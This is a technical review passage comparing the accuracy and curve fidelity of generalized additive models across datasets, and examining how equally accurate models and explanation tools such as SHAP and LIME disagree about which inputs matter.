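The nine algorithms differ mainly in the shapes of curve they tend to produce. EBM, EBM-BF and XGB add up many small decision trees, so each curve is a staircase that can jump wherever a tree splits the data. XGB is the boosting package XGBoost with every tree limited to a single split, which makes each tree depend on one input and the whole model additive. A variant called XGB-L2 makes only one input available to each tree, so the model can't repeatedly split on the strongest input. FLAM also produces staircases, but it penalizes jumps, so its curves have few of them. Spline adds up smooth functions, 50 per input in this study. Logistic regression fits a straight line for each input on the log-odds scale, and the last two algorithms are logistic regressions on inputs cut into up to 255 bins.

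For comparison, the study included a random forest and a version of XGB with deeper trees. Both can represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

All ten datasets have a yes-or-no outcome. Six are medical, and the others concern income, customers cancelling a subscription, credit-card fraud and criminal reoffending (COMPAS). They range in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions, and have between 6 and 57 inputs. The outcome occurs in 63 percent of the breast-tumour cases and 0.17 percent of the card transactions.

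The average AUC over the ten datasets was 0.866 for EBM and XGB, 0.865 for Spline, 0.864 for FLAM, 0.862 for EBM-BF and 0.853 for logistic regression. Chang and colleagues conclude that a user can't choose among the leading GAMs on accuracy alone.

The averages are closer than some of the individual results. EBM and Spline were within 0.006 AUC of each other on seven datasets. EBM was ahead by 0.010 on income prediction and 0.008 on breast tumours, and Spline was ahead by 0.012 on heart disease. The heart disease gap means little, because either algorithm's AUC on that dataset varied by more than 0.06 between random splits. The income gap looks real, because *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) reports almost the same gap on an income task, with 0.927 for EBM and 0.918 for a spline model, and standard deviations of 0.003. So it is fair to call the two algorithms equally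 accurate on most of the datasets, but not on all of them.

On one dataset, MIMIC-II, every GAM predicted deaths in intensive care less accurately than the random forest. The best GAM had an AUC of 0.835, while the random forest had 0.860. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 0.825 to 0.835 for standard additive models and 0.843 to 0.848 for models that also include terms for pairs of inputs. The likely reason is that some inputs interact. If so, even the best possible additive curves only approximate the true pattern in MIMIC-II, and the GAMs differ in how closely they approximate it.

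### Feature density

Chang and colleagues introduced feature density to measure how widely a model spreads its reliance over the inputs. They take a fitted model, remove every curve so that only the constant $f_0$ remains, and record the error on test cases. Then they put the curves back one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the error on a separate validation set, and record the test error after each step. They rescale the test errors so that the first is 100 and the last is 0, plot them, and divide the area under the resulting line by the width of the plot.

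Suppose a model has four inputs, and the rescaled errors are 100, 20, 10, 5 and 0. The first input removes most of the error, and the density is 21. If each input removed an equal share of the error, the sequence would be 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, and the density would be 50. A model that needs only a few of its many inputs has a density near 0.

The average densities over the ten datasets were 21.7 for XGB-L2, 20.4 for EBM, 19.4 for logistic regression, 19.3 for Spline, 18.8 for XGB, 17.2 for FLAM and 16.2 for EBM-BF. For most of the algorithms, this order is what one would expect from how they work. EBM, which cycles through the inputs, had a higher density on all ten datasets than EBM-BF, which greedily picks the most useful input. Spline followed no clear pattern, with the lowest density of all on the income data and the highest on the breast-tumour data.

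A model that spreads its effects over many inputs is right only if the outcome depends on many, so high density is not in itself a sign of fidelity. Density also reveals little about any particular input. On COMPAS, all the densities lay between 17.0 and 18.3, although EBM-BF has an almost flat race curve and EBM does not. A user worried about race would learn more from the race curve. Chang and colleagues nevertheless count high density in a model's favour, because sparse models can hide biases and miss patterns in rare groups, and this choice affects their final recommendation.

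### Bias as a stand-in for fidelity

For real data, Chang and colleagues used statistical bias as a proxy for infidelity. If two algorithms have the same expected error, the one with lower bias has higher variance, but its average prediction over many samples is closer to the true pattern.

Their procedure has several steps:

1. Set aside a random 15 percent of the dataset for testing.
2. Draw a random half of the remaining cases and fit a model to it. Do this five times.
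3. Average the five models' predictions and compute the error of that average on the test cases.
4. Repeat the whole process for eight rounds and average the results.
5. Rank the algorithms on each dataset, then average the ranks over the ten datasets.

XGB had the lowest bias by this measure, followed by FLAM, though both had high variance. XGB-L2, Spline and EBM came next on bias and had much lower variance. EBM and Spline tie on bias in the study's summary of results.

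The error in step 3 still contains the noise in the outcome. That doesn't change the ranking, because the noise is the same for every algorithm tested on the same cases, but it makes it hard to tell whether a difference in rank reflects a large difference in bias or a tiny one. The error also contains some variance, since five models are too few to average it all away. Under squared error, if each model has variance $V$ and the errors of any two have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

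$$V\,\frac{1+4c}{5}$$

If the errors were independent, averaging over the five samples would leave a fifth of the variance. The errors are probably correlated, because the samples come from the same training cases and any two share about half their cases. At a correlation of $c = 0.5$, three fifths of the variance would remain. This leftover variance raises the measured bias of XGB and FLAM most, so their true advantage in bias may be larger than it appears.

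A more basic limitation is that the proxy, the test error of five averaged models, is itself a predictive score. It can detect that Spline rounds off a jump, because the rounding shifts predictions for patients near the jump. But when two inputs are so highly correlated that attributing one's effect to the other hardly changes the predictions, the proxy can't detect the mistake. The study needed data with known curves to detect that kind of error.

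### Recovering known curves

To make such data, Chang and colleagues took six of the ten datasets: breast tumours, subscription cancellations, heart disease, MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III (a later collection of intensive-care records) and pneumonia. They fitted five GAMs to each, using EBM, XGB, Spline, FLAM and logistic regression. For each fitted model, they kept the real inputs but replaced the outcomes with ones generated from the model, so its curves were the true curves for that dataset. This gave thirty semi-synthetic datasets. COMPAS was not among the six, so the study did not test how well the algorithms recover a known race curve.

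They fitted every algorithm to the generated data and measured the distance between its curves and the true ones. If $g_j$ is the true curve for input $j$ and $f_j$ the learned one, the distance is the average over all cases of

$$\sum_j |f_j(x_j) - g_j(x_j)|$$

If a model assigns the effect of $x_2$ to its near-duplicate $x_1$, its curves for both features are wrong. The two errors can cancel in a prediction, but both add to the distance.

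On each semi-synthetic dataset, Chang and colleagues rescaled the distances so that the algorithm closest to the truth scored 100 and the furthest scored 0. The choice of generator clearly affected the results, which they call generator bias. For systolic blood pressure in MIMIC-II, Spline followed the true curve well when Spline had generated the data and poorly when FLAM had, and the reverse held for FLAM. If they had used only one generator, they would mostly have found out which algorithm resembles it.

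To correct for this, they took each algorithm's worst score over the five generators, because a user with real data doesn't know whether the true curves are smooth, jumpy or straight. Averaged over the six datasets, the worst-case scores were 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for XGB, 38.1 for EBM, 35.1 for Spline, 22.8 for EBM-BF and 20.3 for logistic regression. EBM and EBM-BF differ mainly in the order in which they use the inputs, and their average AUCs on the real datasets differ by only 0.004, yet EBM-BF has a much lower fidelity score.

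The generators are the same algorithms that are being compared, so each algorithm could have an advantage on data from its own generator. Judging each algorithm by its worst score largely solves this problem, because that score will seldom come from its own generator. But the worst case covers only these five generators, which are all additive. None of the thirty datasets therefore contains the interactions that MIMIC-II seems to have, and an algorithm that recovers additive curves well might still distort them when the real pattern isn't additive.

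EBM's lead over Spline is less solid than the averages suggest. Spline had the higher worst-case score on four of the six datasets:

| Dataset | EBM | Spline | XGB | FLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0 | 13.3 | 30.3 | 22.9 |
| Subscriptions | 13.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 20.3 |
| Heart disease | 68.7 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 86.9 |
| MIMIC-II | 61.2 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| MIMIC-III | 45.3 | 51.2 | 70.1 | 65.2 |
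| Pneumonia | 40.0 | 3.6 | 60.2 | 64.4 |

EBM has the highest average score because of a 36-point advantage on the pneumonia data and a smaller one on the subscription data. Its score of 0 on the breast-tumour data means that, for at least one generator, its curves were further from the truth than those of all seven other methods. Logistic regression scored highest on that dataset, with 42.5. The dataset has only 569 cases and 30 inputs, which may favour a rigid algorithm.

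The scores also don't show how large the errors are. Three algorithms that missed the true curves by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 would score 100, 50 and 0, even though the choice between them would hardly matter. If they missed by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the choice would matter a lot, but they would get the same scores.

Because the distance is averaged over all patients and summed over all inputs, it can also be small when a model misses something a doctor would want to know. On the real MIMIC-II data, Spline smooths over the sharp drop in risk at the filled-in oxygen readings. Yet its worst-case score of 72.7 on the semi-synthetic versions is the second highest of any algorithm, because one missed drop in the curve for one of 17 inputs adds little to the total distance. A user who cares about such details needs a different measure, such as the largest error on the curve where there are enough cases to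 judge.

The tree models had the opposite fault of learning sudden changes where the true curve was smooth. When Spline had generated the data, the true blood-pressure curve in MIMIC-II was smooth, but EBM and XGB learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. On real patient data, Chang and colleagues had seen dips near 175, 200 and 225 in the tree models' curves and attributed them to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The thresholds are real and the explanation may well be right, but the dips are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because trees can produce sudden changes at 175 and 225 even when the true curve has none. Trees may split there because of how the readings cluster, which is the same in the real and the semi-synthetic data.

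### When a good AUC rank misleads

Chang and colleagues tested their warning most directly by comparing each algorithm's AUC rank with its fidelity rank on each of the thirty semi-synthetic datasets. With 1 as the best rank, they subtracted the AUC rank from the fidelity rank. An algorithm that came first on AUC and fourth on fidelity has a gap of 3, and would mislead someone who took its accuracy as a sign of fidelity. The researchers set negative gaps to 0, since an algorithm that ranks better on fidelity than on AUC does not mislead in this way. The average gap was 0.47 for EBM, 0.50 for FLAM, 0.62 for XGB, 0.63 for logistic regression, 0.87 for EBM-BF and 1.22 for Spline.

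The study gives no benchmark for these numbers, but one is easy to work out. Suppose there are $k$ algorithms and the two rankings have nothing to do with each other. Of the $k^2$ equally likely pairs of ranks, $k-d$ have a fidelity rank exactly $d$ places worse than the AUC rank. The average gap is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{d=1}^{k-1} d\,(k-d) = \frac{k^2-1}{6k}$$

The chance value, expected if AUC rank carried no information about fidelity rank, is 0.97 for six algorithms and 1.31 for eight. Either figure could apply, because the results for this measure cover six algorithms and those for worst-case fidelity cover eight. Spline did somewhat worse than chance by the first figure and slightly better by the second. EBM and FLAM had about half the chance value or less.

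The six gaps average 0.72. If these six were the only algorithms ranked, chance would give an average of 0.97, so accuracy was only slightly informative about fidelity in this experiment. Random error in the AUC ranks probably weakens the connection. A test set with 15 percent of the heart patients has about 69 people, and the AUC can vary a lot with so few, as it did in the real heart data. Two algorithms with equally good curves could easily swap ranks by luck, and each swap can create a gap.

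The benchmark also depends on how an algorithm usually ranks on AUC. With six algorithms and random fidelity ranks, one that always came first on AUC would average a gap of 2.5, one that always came third would average 1.0, and one that always came last would always have a gap of 0. Logistic regression ranked well below the leaders on the real datasets, so random fidelity ranks would give it a smaller gap than theirs, which makes its 0.63 less impressive than XGB's 0.62.

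Small differences between the gaps are probably due to chance. If six algorithms were ranked at random on thirty independent datasets, an average gap would have a standard error of about 0.26. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the datasets come in groups of five that share the same inputs and so are not independent. Chang and colleagues treat 0.47 and 0.50 as a tie, and likewise 0.62 and 0.63. The difference between Spline and EBM is 0.75, which is large enough to take seriously but is not overwhelming evidence.

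Spline's result also depends on the mix of generators. Three of the five, EBM, XGB and FLAM, produce step-shaped curves, so eighteen of the thirty datasets have jumpy true curves. Chang and colleagues found that Spline's gap was largest on such data. With more smooth generators, its average would presumably have been lower than 1.22. The result therefore shows that splines can combine a good AUC with poor fidelity when the true curves are jumpy. The experiment could not measure how often real patterns are jumpy, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

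The main results for the six algorithms are:

| Algorithm | Average AUC | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity | Average rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 | 0.47 |
| XGB | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 | 0.62 |
| Spline | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 | 0.50 |
| EBM-BF | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 0.63 |

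The first two columns come from the ten real datasets and the last two from the semi-synthetic ones. FLAM had the second-lowest density of the six but the highest worst-case fidelity, which is another reason not to treat density as a sign of fidelity.

### Does the recommendation follow?

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs such as EBM and XGB as the best balance of the six properties they studied. They base this on ranking five algorithms on each property and adding up the ranks, with lower totals being better. EBM had 12.5, XGB 13, FLAM 17, Spline 22 and logistic regression 25.5. Five of the properties were accuracy, density, bias, worst-case fidelity and the rank gap. The sixth was how well each algorithm shows anomalies in the data, which they judged by eye.

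EBM ranks first only if density counts as a virtue. Without that property, the totals are 9 for XGB, 11.5 for EBM, 12 for FLAM, 19.5 for Spline and 23 for logistic regression. With only the three properties that concern fidelity (bias, worst-case recovery and the rank gap), FLAM, which does not use trees, has the lowest and best total at 5, followed by XGB with 6 and EBM with 8.5. XGB is near the top however the properties are weighted, so the case for XGB is stronger than the case for EBM or for trees in general.

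The evidence against splines is also more limited than it looks from the totals. Spline ties with EBM on bias and on worst-case fidelity. On fidelity, only the rank gap separates the two, and that gap depends on the mix of generators. The Spline results also come from one piece of software, pyGAM, with one main setting, and a different spline method might have done better or worse. Chang and colleagues tried two kinds of spline from mgcv, an R package, but left them out because they were numerically unstable on the breast-tumour and subscription data.

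Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, had a stake in the outcome because he helped to develop EBM and co-wrote the 2019 paper on InterpretML, the software package that provides it. The study also grew out of an internship at Microsoft Research. The published tables show little sign of favouritism, since they rank EBM third on worst-case fidelity and include its score of 0 on breast tumours. A preference could most easily have influenced the conclusion, perhaps unintentionally, through the choice of properties and the equal weight given to each.

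An abstract of the paper on Microsoft's website is more cautious and recommends tree-based GAMs "for the kinds of problems and dataset sizes we worked with." The paper's discussion adds that the study did not look at the small datasets common in research on splines, where a preference for smooth curves can make up for a lack of cases. Results on the study's two smallest datasets are consistent with this. Logistic regression and Spline had the highest AUCs of the nine GAMs on heart disease, and logistic regression had the highest worst-case fidelity on breast tumours.

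These objections weaken the study's recommendation more than its warning about accuracy. Spline and FLAM had average AUCs within 0.001 of each other on real data, but their worst-case fidelity scores were 35.1 and 53.8. EBM and XGB tied on AUC but differed in fidelity. The exact scores depend on the generators and the scaling, but the visible differences between curves fitted to the same real data do not.

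### Later comparisons

Newer comparisons confirm that many GAMs are close in accuracy. Xiong and colleagues tested a spline model, EBM and three neural additive models, whose AUCs on MIMIC-III ranged from 0.806 to 0.814. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which Kruschel and colleagues tested seven GAMs on twenty datasets and found them competitive with more complex models. Kruschel and colleagues scored interpretability by six properties, including sparsity, smoothness and how easily a user can plot the model. The six do not include fidelity, so a model could score well on all of them even if its curves were wrong.

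Other researchers plot competing curves without settling which is right. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) compares three additive methods on one dataset, notes that one draws rougher curves, and leaves to further analysis which of the two smoother models is more meaningful. The studies that do settle the question use data generated from a known formula. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated an outcome that depends directly on the inputs $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, where $x_5$ is $x_3^2$ plus a little noise. A neural additive model given these three inputs had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced $x_5$ with $x_3$, the error was 0.539, a difference close to the standard deviation across random starts (about 0.01). The second model was almost as accurate, even though it drew a clear curve for an input with no direct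 effect.

*DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) presents a model that predicts how long patients survive and lets the user adjust how smooth or jagged its curves are. The model divides each input into bins. Learning each bin separately would make the curves jagged, so the model blends neighbouring bins to smooth them. On synthetic data, its curves came closer to the true ones than those of earlier models of this kind. On real data, it predicted about as well as the alternatives, so a user choosing by score alone would have no reason to prefer it.

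Whether trees or smooth curves work better seems to depend on the data. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) compared neural additive models on six regression datasets with TEAM, a set of averaged one-split trees much like the XGB model of 2021. For the strength of concrete, where the effects have sharp thresholds, TEAM had a squared error of 32, against 48 for the best fully additive neural model. For the age of abalone, where the relationships are smooth, the best neural model had an error of 4.41 and TEAM 4.71, although both varied by about 0.4 or more between runs. Di Cecco developed TEAM, but these results make sense given the shapes each method tends to produce. Trees can also miss sharp features. In *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (2023), EBM fitted a peak and a dip in stock data poorly. That paper promotes a rival method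 and switched off EBM's averaging over resampled data, so it is weak evidence against EBM as normally used.

Di Cecco also found more agreement between methods than one would expect from the COMPAS curves. On California house prices, four additive methods produced nearly the same curves where there were many cases and differed only at extreme values with few cases. This is one dataset, and Di Cecco cautions that where inputs are strongly correlated, the methods may agree partly because they all tend to produce smooth curves.

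Smoothness may have an advantage that the 2021 study did not test. Dimitriadis and colleagues built a spline model with pairs of inputs and compared it with LightGBM, a leading tree-based method that isn't limited to additive models. On forty regression datasets, they removed a connected region from the interior of the data before training, then tested the models on that region. The spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' observation that Spline extrapolates overconfidently where there are few cases, because filling a gap with data on all sides is easier than continuing a curve past its last data point. However, Dimitriadis and colleagues measured the accuracy of predictions and did not check the curves against known ones.

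The 2021 scores for EBM don't apply directly to the current version, because the algorithm has changed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, EBM has by default mixed greedy steps with cyclic ones and smoothed its curves since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024. The developers say that this can improve accuracy but may change the curves. The default is now ten greedy steps for each cyclic step, so EBM chooses inputs more like EBM-BF, which did much worse than EBM on fidelity in 2021. But it still visits every input regularly, and the smoothing is new, so its fidelity could be better or worse than that of either 2021 algorithm. Users who want something close to the older EBM can set the proportion of greedy steps to zero.

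The smoothing addresses the false jumps. The algorithm starts with trees that split at random points, which gives each curve a smooth basic shape, then looks for the best splits to capture sharp changes. In a demonstration called *Smoothing EBMs*, the developers generated 50,000 cases from known curves, including a cosine, a square wave and a sawtooth, and report that the model recovered them. They judged this by eye on a single dataset, using ten times the default amount of smoothing and an extra penalty. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) reports that EBM's curves settle quickly as the number of cases grows. But a curve can settle on the wrong shape if the algorithm has a consistent bias toward it, so testing whether the shapes are right still requires comparing them with known curves.

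## How often do equally accurate models disagree, and what decides which account a user gets?

A user with real data can't check a model's account against the true curves, but can fit several models that score about equally well and compare their accounts. If two accounts contradict each other, the user knows that at least one is wrong.

The comparison also gives a minimum size for the error. If $g$ is the true curve for an input, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two learned curves, and $d$ is the average gap between two curves, then

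$$d(f_1,f_2) \le d(f_1,g) + d(f_2,g)$$

so at least one learned curve lies half of $d(f_1,f_2)$ or more from the true one. If one model adds 0.3 to the log odds of re-arrest for some group and another adds nothing, one of them is off by at least 0.15. For claims about direction, counting is enough. If 60 of 100 equally accurate models have risk rising with an input and 40 have it falling, at least 40 are wrong.

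Even if all 100 models show risk rising, they could all be wrong, because models built in similar ways can share an error. On Chang and colleagues' semi-synthetic blood-pressure data, EBM and XGB learned the same false jumps, and a user who compared only those two would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Disagreement between two models shows that at least one misdescribes the data only if two conditions hold. First, the models' claims must answer the same question, which they often don't when the claims are about feature importance. One loan model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on credit history. Both descriptions of the models are true, and they conflict only if someone reads each as a finding about which input matters most in the population, under a single definition of importance. Second, the difference must come from the models, not from random variation in the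 tool that explains them.

### How often the leading input changes

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, measured how often changing the model lowers the rank of the most important input. They fitted a random forest with default settings to each of 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and identified the input with the largest average absolute SHAP value. They then ran auto-sklearn, a program that tries many algorithms and settings, for an hour per dataset, optimizing only for accuracy. Among the models that outperformed the forest, they counted those in which the forest's top input was no longer in the top three.

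In about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models the search found displaced the forest's top input. In a similar share, almost all of them did. So in roughly two thirds of the datasets, replacing the forest with a more accurate model could have changed someone's view of which input matters most.

These shares depend on the study's design. An input can drop out of the top three more easily when there are fifty inputs than when there are five, and a longer search might have found more exceptions. Every model counted was also more accurate than the forest, so the comparison is not quite between equally accurate models. Where almost all the better models displaced the forest's leading input, they may have agreed with one another, and the forest may have been wrong. In that case, choosing a more accurate model would have given the user a better account. Datasets where some of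 the better models kept the input in the top three and others did not are clearer evidence of conflict.

Sharma and colleagues were worried about analysts who search through many accurate models for one whose explanation suits them, which they call X-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, turned this risk into a score called explanation hackability. They list the $k$ most important inputs of each model in the Rashomon set and find the input that appears on the most lists. The score is

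$$1 - \max_{f}\frac{\text{near-equal models with input } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-equal models}}$$

If nine of ten near-equal models have income in their top three, and no other input appears on more lists, the score is 0.1.

They applied it to AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that search for models automatically, as auto-sklearn does, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Each tool had two hours for each of four splits of the data. Their best models performed almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O. But AutoGluon's median hackability was close to 0 and rose slowly as the tolerance widened, while H2O's was higher at every tolerance and varied more between datasets. Users' choice of software probably has little to do with explanations, but it can affect how much the available accounts conflict.

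The score has an important weakness, since a value of 0 requires agreement on only one input. Suppose all the loan models that perform almost equally well have income among their top three inputs, but the other two inputs differ from model to model. The score is still 0, and the models might not even agree on whether higher income raises or lowers the risk. Woźnica and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that at 0 no manipulation of the narrative is possible without losing performance.

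Hackability also has a ceiling that depends on the number of inputs. Each list has $k$ places, so with $p$ inputs the average input appears on a fraction $k/p$ of the lists, and the most common one appears on at least that fraction. Hackability therefore can't exceed $1-k/p$. With top-three lists, the ceiling is 0.4 for five inputs and 0.97 for a hundred, which makes scores hard to compare between datasets.

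Some of the gap between the two tools may come from how the researchers measured importance. They shuffled inputs for every AutoGluon model and most H2O models, but used a measure based on internal weights for H2O's neural networks, an inconsistency they acknowledge. Different measures can rank inputs differently even for the same model. Neural networks made up 12 percent of H2O's near-equal models at a tolerance of 1 percent and 30 percent at a tolerance of 15 percent, so mixing measures could also have inflated the rise in disagreement as the tolerance grew. The researchers also limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors. But H2O's near-equal models also disagreed more in their predictions, which can be compared without any importance measure, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the models themselves.

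Models trained with the same algorithm can still disagree about which inputs matter. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this effect, which earlier work had mostly reported as anecdotes. They trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tables of data and 20 larger ones on news articles, changing only the random starting weights, and kept those within 5 percent of the best accuracy. The networks' outputs were almost identical, with an average distance of 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared the networks' lists of most important inputs only on cases where both networks predicted the same label, and the lists still differed widely in nearly all comparisons.

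The size of the disagreement depended on how it was measured. For gradient-based explanations on the simpler tabular datasets, the models' raw importance values were close, but their lists of top inputs differed a lot. A tiny change can reorder inputs that have nearly equal importance, so comparing top-three or top-ten lists can overstate how much two models differ.

### A gene list that depends on a tuning range

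In genomics, the ranked list is often the finding itself, because it determines which genes other researchers go on to study. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and contained 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal ones. Each model minimises

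$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \ell_i$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of gene $j$ and $\ell_i$ is the log loss for patient $i$. The first term penalises large weights. A small $C$ makes this penalty dominate, and a large $C$ lets the model follow the training data more closely. Bensmail used 100 values of $C$, from 0.001 to 1,000, on each of 100 random splits into training and test patients. For given patients and a given $C$, the formula has only one solution, so models fitted to the same split differ only because $C$ differs.

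Accuracy averaged 98.4 percent and differed by 0.21 percentage points between the strong-penalty and weak-penalty ends of the range. To compare the models' accounts, Bensmail averaged each model's explanations over 200 test patients and ranked the genes. With LIME explanations, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits at the strong-penalty end and in none at the weak-penalty end. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits at the strong end and 87 at the weak end. The change was gradual and happened mostly between $C$ values of about 0.01 and 1.

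The overall top-50 lists for the strongest and weakest penalties still shared about 34 genes. Six genes appeared in both penalties' top-50 lists in at least 99 of the 100 splits.

Calling these models "equally accurate" is also slightly generous. Bensmail counts two groups of models as equivalent if their accuracy rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the error rate is only 1.6 percent, so one point is more than half of all the mistakes. The actual gap was 0.21 points, which means the strong-penalty models made about one-eighth fewer mistakes. They were also ahead in 96 of the 100 splits, as Bensmail reports. Log loss might have separated the two groups more clearly.

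Whether the two lists contradict each other depends on how a researcher reads them. At the solution, each weight satisfies

$$w_j = C\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the activity of gene $j$ in patient $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for a tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability. As $C$ approaches 0, the weights shrink and every $p_i$ approaches the overall tumour rate, so each weight becomes proportional to the gene's own covariance with the outcome. With a weak penalty, a weight reflects what the gene adds once the model has taken the other genes into account, and suppressor variables can receive large weights. The strong-penalty list should therefore lean towards genes that separate tumours from normal tissue by themselves.

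Bensmail's comparison of 30 sites that supplied tissue fits this reading but does not prove it. Of the twelve genes most typical of the strong-penalty end, ten separated tumour from normal tissue in the same direction at a majority of sites. Only five of the twelve most typical of the weak-penalty end did so. HMGCS2 was clearly lower in tumours at 24 sites and clearly higher at 2, and CCK was lower at 22 and higher at 1, so both genes look like real markers of cancer. Both lists can be correct as lists of genes associated with tumours, but they can't both be correct as lists of the 50 genes that matter most under one definition.

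Which list a user sees depends on ordinary software settings. Scikit-learn, a widely used package, fits logistic regression with $C=1$ by default, and that value was on the weak-penalty side in every split. Another common choice, $C=0.1$, was on the strong-penalty side in 26 splits and the weak-penalty side in 74. Scikit-learn's automatic search tries ten values of $C$, some on each side, and returns whichever scores best.

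Many researchers in this field fit models over a grid of settings, average the explanations and publish the top genes, hoping for a more stable result than a single model would give. Bensmail simulated researchers who each drew ten splits, fitted ten values of $C$ to each, and reported the top 50 genes of the average. When the grid ran from 0.01 to 10, HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports. Only one of the ten values lay in the region with the strongest penalties, so models fitted with the other nine dominated the average.

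Bensmail then moved the grid along the range while keeping its width the same, with 50 simulated researchers at each of seven positions. Eleven genes were reliably in the top 50 only under the strongest penalties, and four only under weak ones. The reports recovered them as follows:

| Centre of the grid ($C$) | Closest single model ($C$) | Strong-penalty genes recovered | Weak-penalty genes recovered |
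|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across the 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the researcher's grid and the $C$ of the model closest to the report had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the closest model has to come from the researcher's own grid. If that model were a random point on each grid, the Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the two values would be about 0.7, compared with the observed 0.88. The recovered genes are more informative than the correlation because they show what a reader of the report would miss.

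The effect also extended to the genes a laboratory might follow up. Bensmail removed the 25 genes common to both ends, which a researcher would treat as known biology, and took the next ten from each report. Reports from grids centred at 0.01 and at 10 shared an average of 2.4 of those ten genes, although the average accuracy of the models in the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points. With the common genes included, the reports shared 6.8 of their top ten.

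Averaging also produced gene lists that were not the explanation given by any of the models whose accuracy the researchers had tested. With the grid from 0.01 to 10, the typical reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with one fitted model, but for 43 of the 50 researchers, the list combined genes from both ends more fully than any model they had fitted.

In a second case, Bensmail rebuilt Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow for predicting which tumours resist radiation. The data covered 915 tumour samples and 22,835 genes, and Bensmail refitted the workflow on 20 random resamples of the patients. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Random lists would be expected to share 0.1, so the refits had found some common signal, but most of each list was different. No gene in the averaged list of 50 was in the top 50 of all 20 refits, and the closest refit had only 23 of the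 averaged list's genes in its top 50. A separately processed version of the same data gave a similar result.

The averaged list in this reconstruction is not the one Lewis and Kemp published. The refits had AUCs from 0.745 to 0.883, so they were less clearly equal in accuracy than the tumour models. Each refit had its own test group of 183 patients, so some of that spread is chance, but some may reflect real differences in accuracy. The case is therefore better evidence that resampling changes the account than that equally accurate models disagree.

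Bensmail does not say how common either problem is. Bensmail has applied for patents on the analysis method and so has an interest in showing that researchers need such a check. However, the central comparison is easy to repeat because it needs only public data and a standard algorithm.

### Random variation in the explanation

Two SHAP explanations of the same case can differ even when the model is the same, because in practice SHAP fills in unknown inputs from a small background sample of cases, and the values vary somewhat with the sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this variation from differences between models. They retrained models with new random seeds while holding the explanation settings fixed, then held a model fixed and explained the same cases five times, each with a different background sample of 100 cases.

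The datasets covered diabetes (392 people), German loan applicants (988), incomes in Virginia (45,960) and American credit (45,000, from a dataset called Give Me Some Credit). The researchers kept the model fixed, compared the top three inputs in every pair of runs, and counted the pairs that differed by more than a reference level taken from randomly perturbed rankings. For the worst-affected type of model, a neural network designed for tables, the share was 24 percent on incomes, 28 percent on German loans, 30 percent on diabetes and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. The most important input differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs on Give Me Some Credit, so a rejected applicant could receive a different main reason from another run on the same model.

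The top-ranked input was much more stable on the German loan and diabetes data, where the usual leader ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs. As in Müller and colleagues' experiment, the amount of disagreement depended on how it was measured. The plain distance between sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded its reference level, but small changes in value were enough to reorder inputs of similar importance.

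Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones, though some types of model were exceptions. This makes sense because more training cases make the fitted models more alike but don't enlarge the background sample. A user with a large dataset who gets different SHAP rankings from two models should therefore explain the same model again with a new background sample before concluding that the models disagree. This can be slow. Explaining 9,000 cases from Give Me Some Credit a single time took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

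A steadier explanation isn't necessarily closer to the right one, because repeated runs of one tool can give the same misleading answer, just as different models can. Summarising the background data as a few clusters greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the resulting top three differed from those computed with the full background by more than the reference level in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons.

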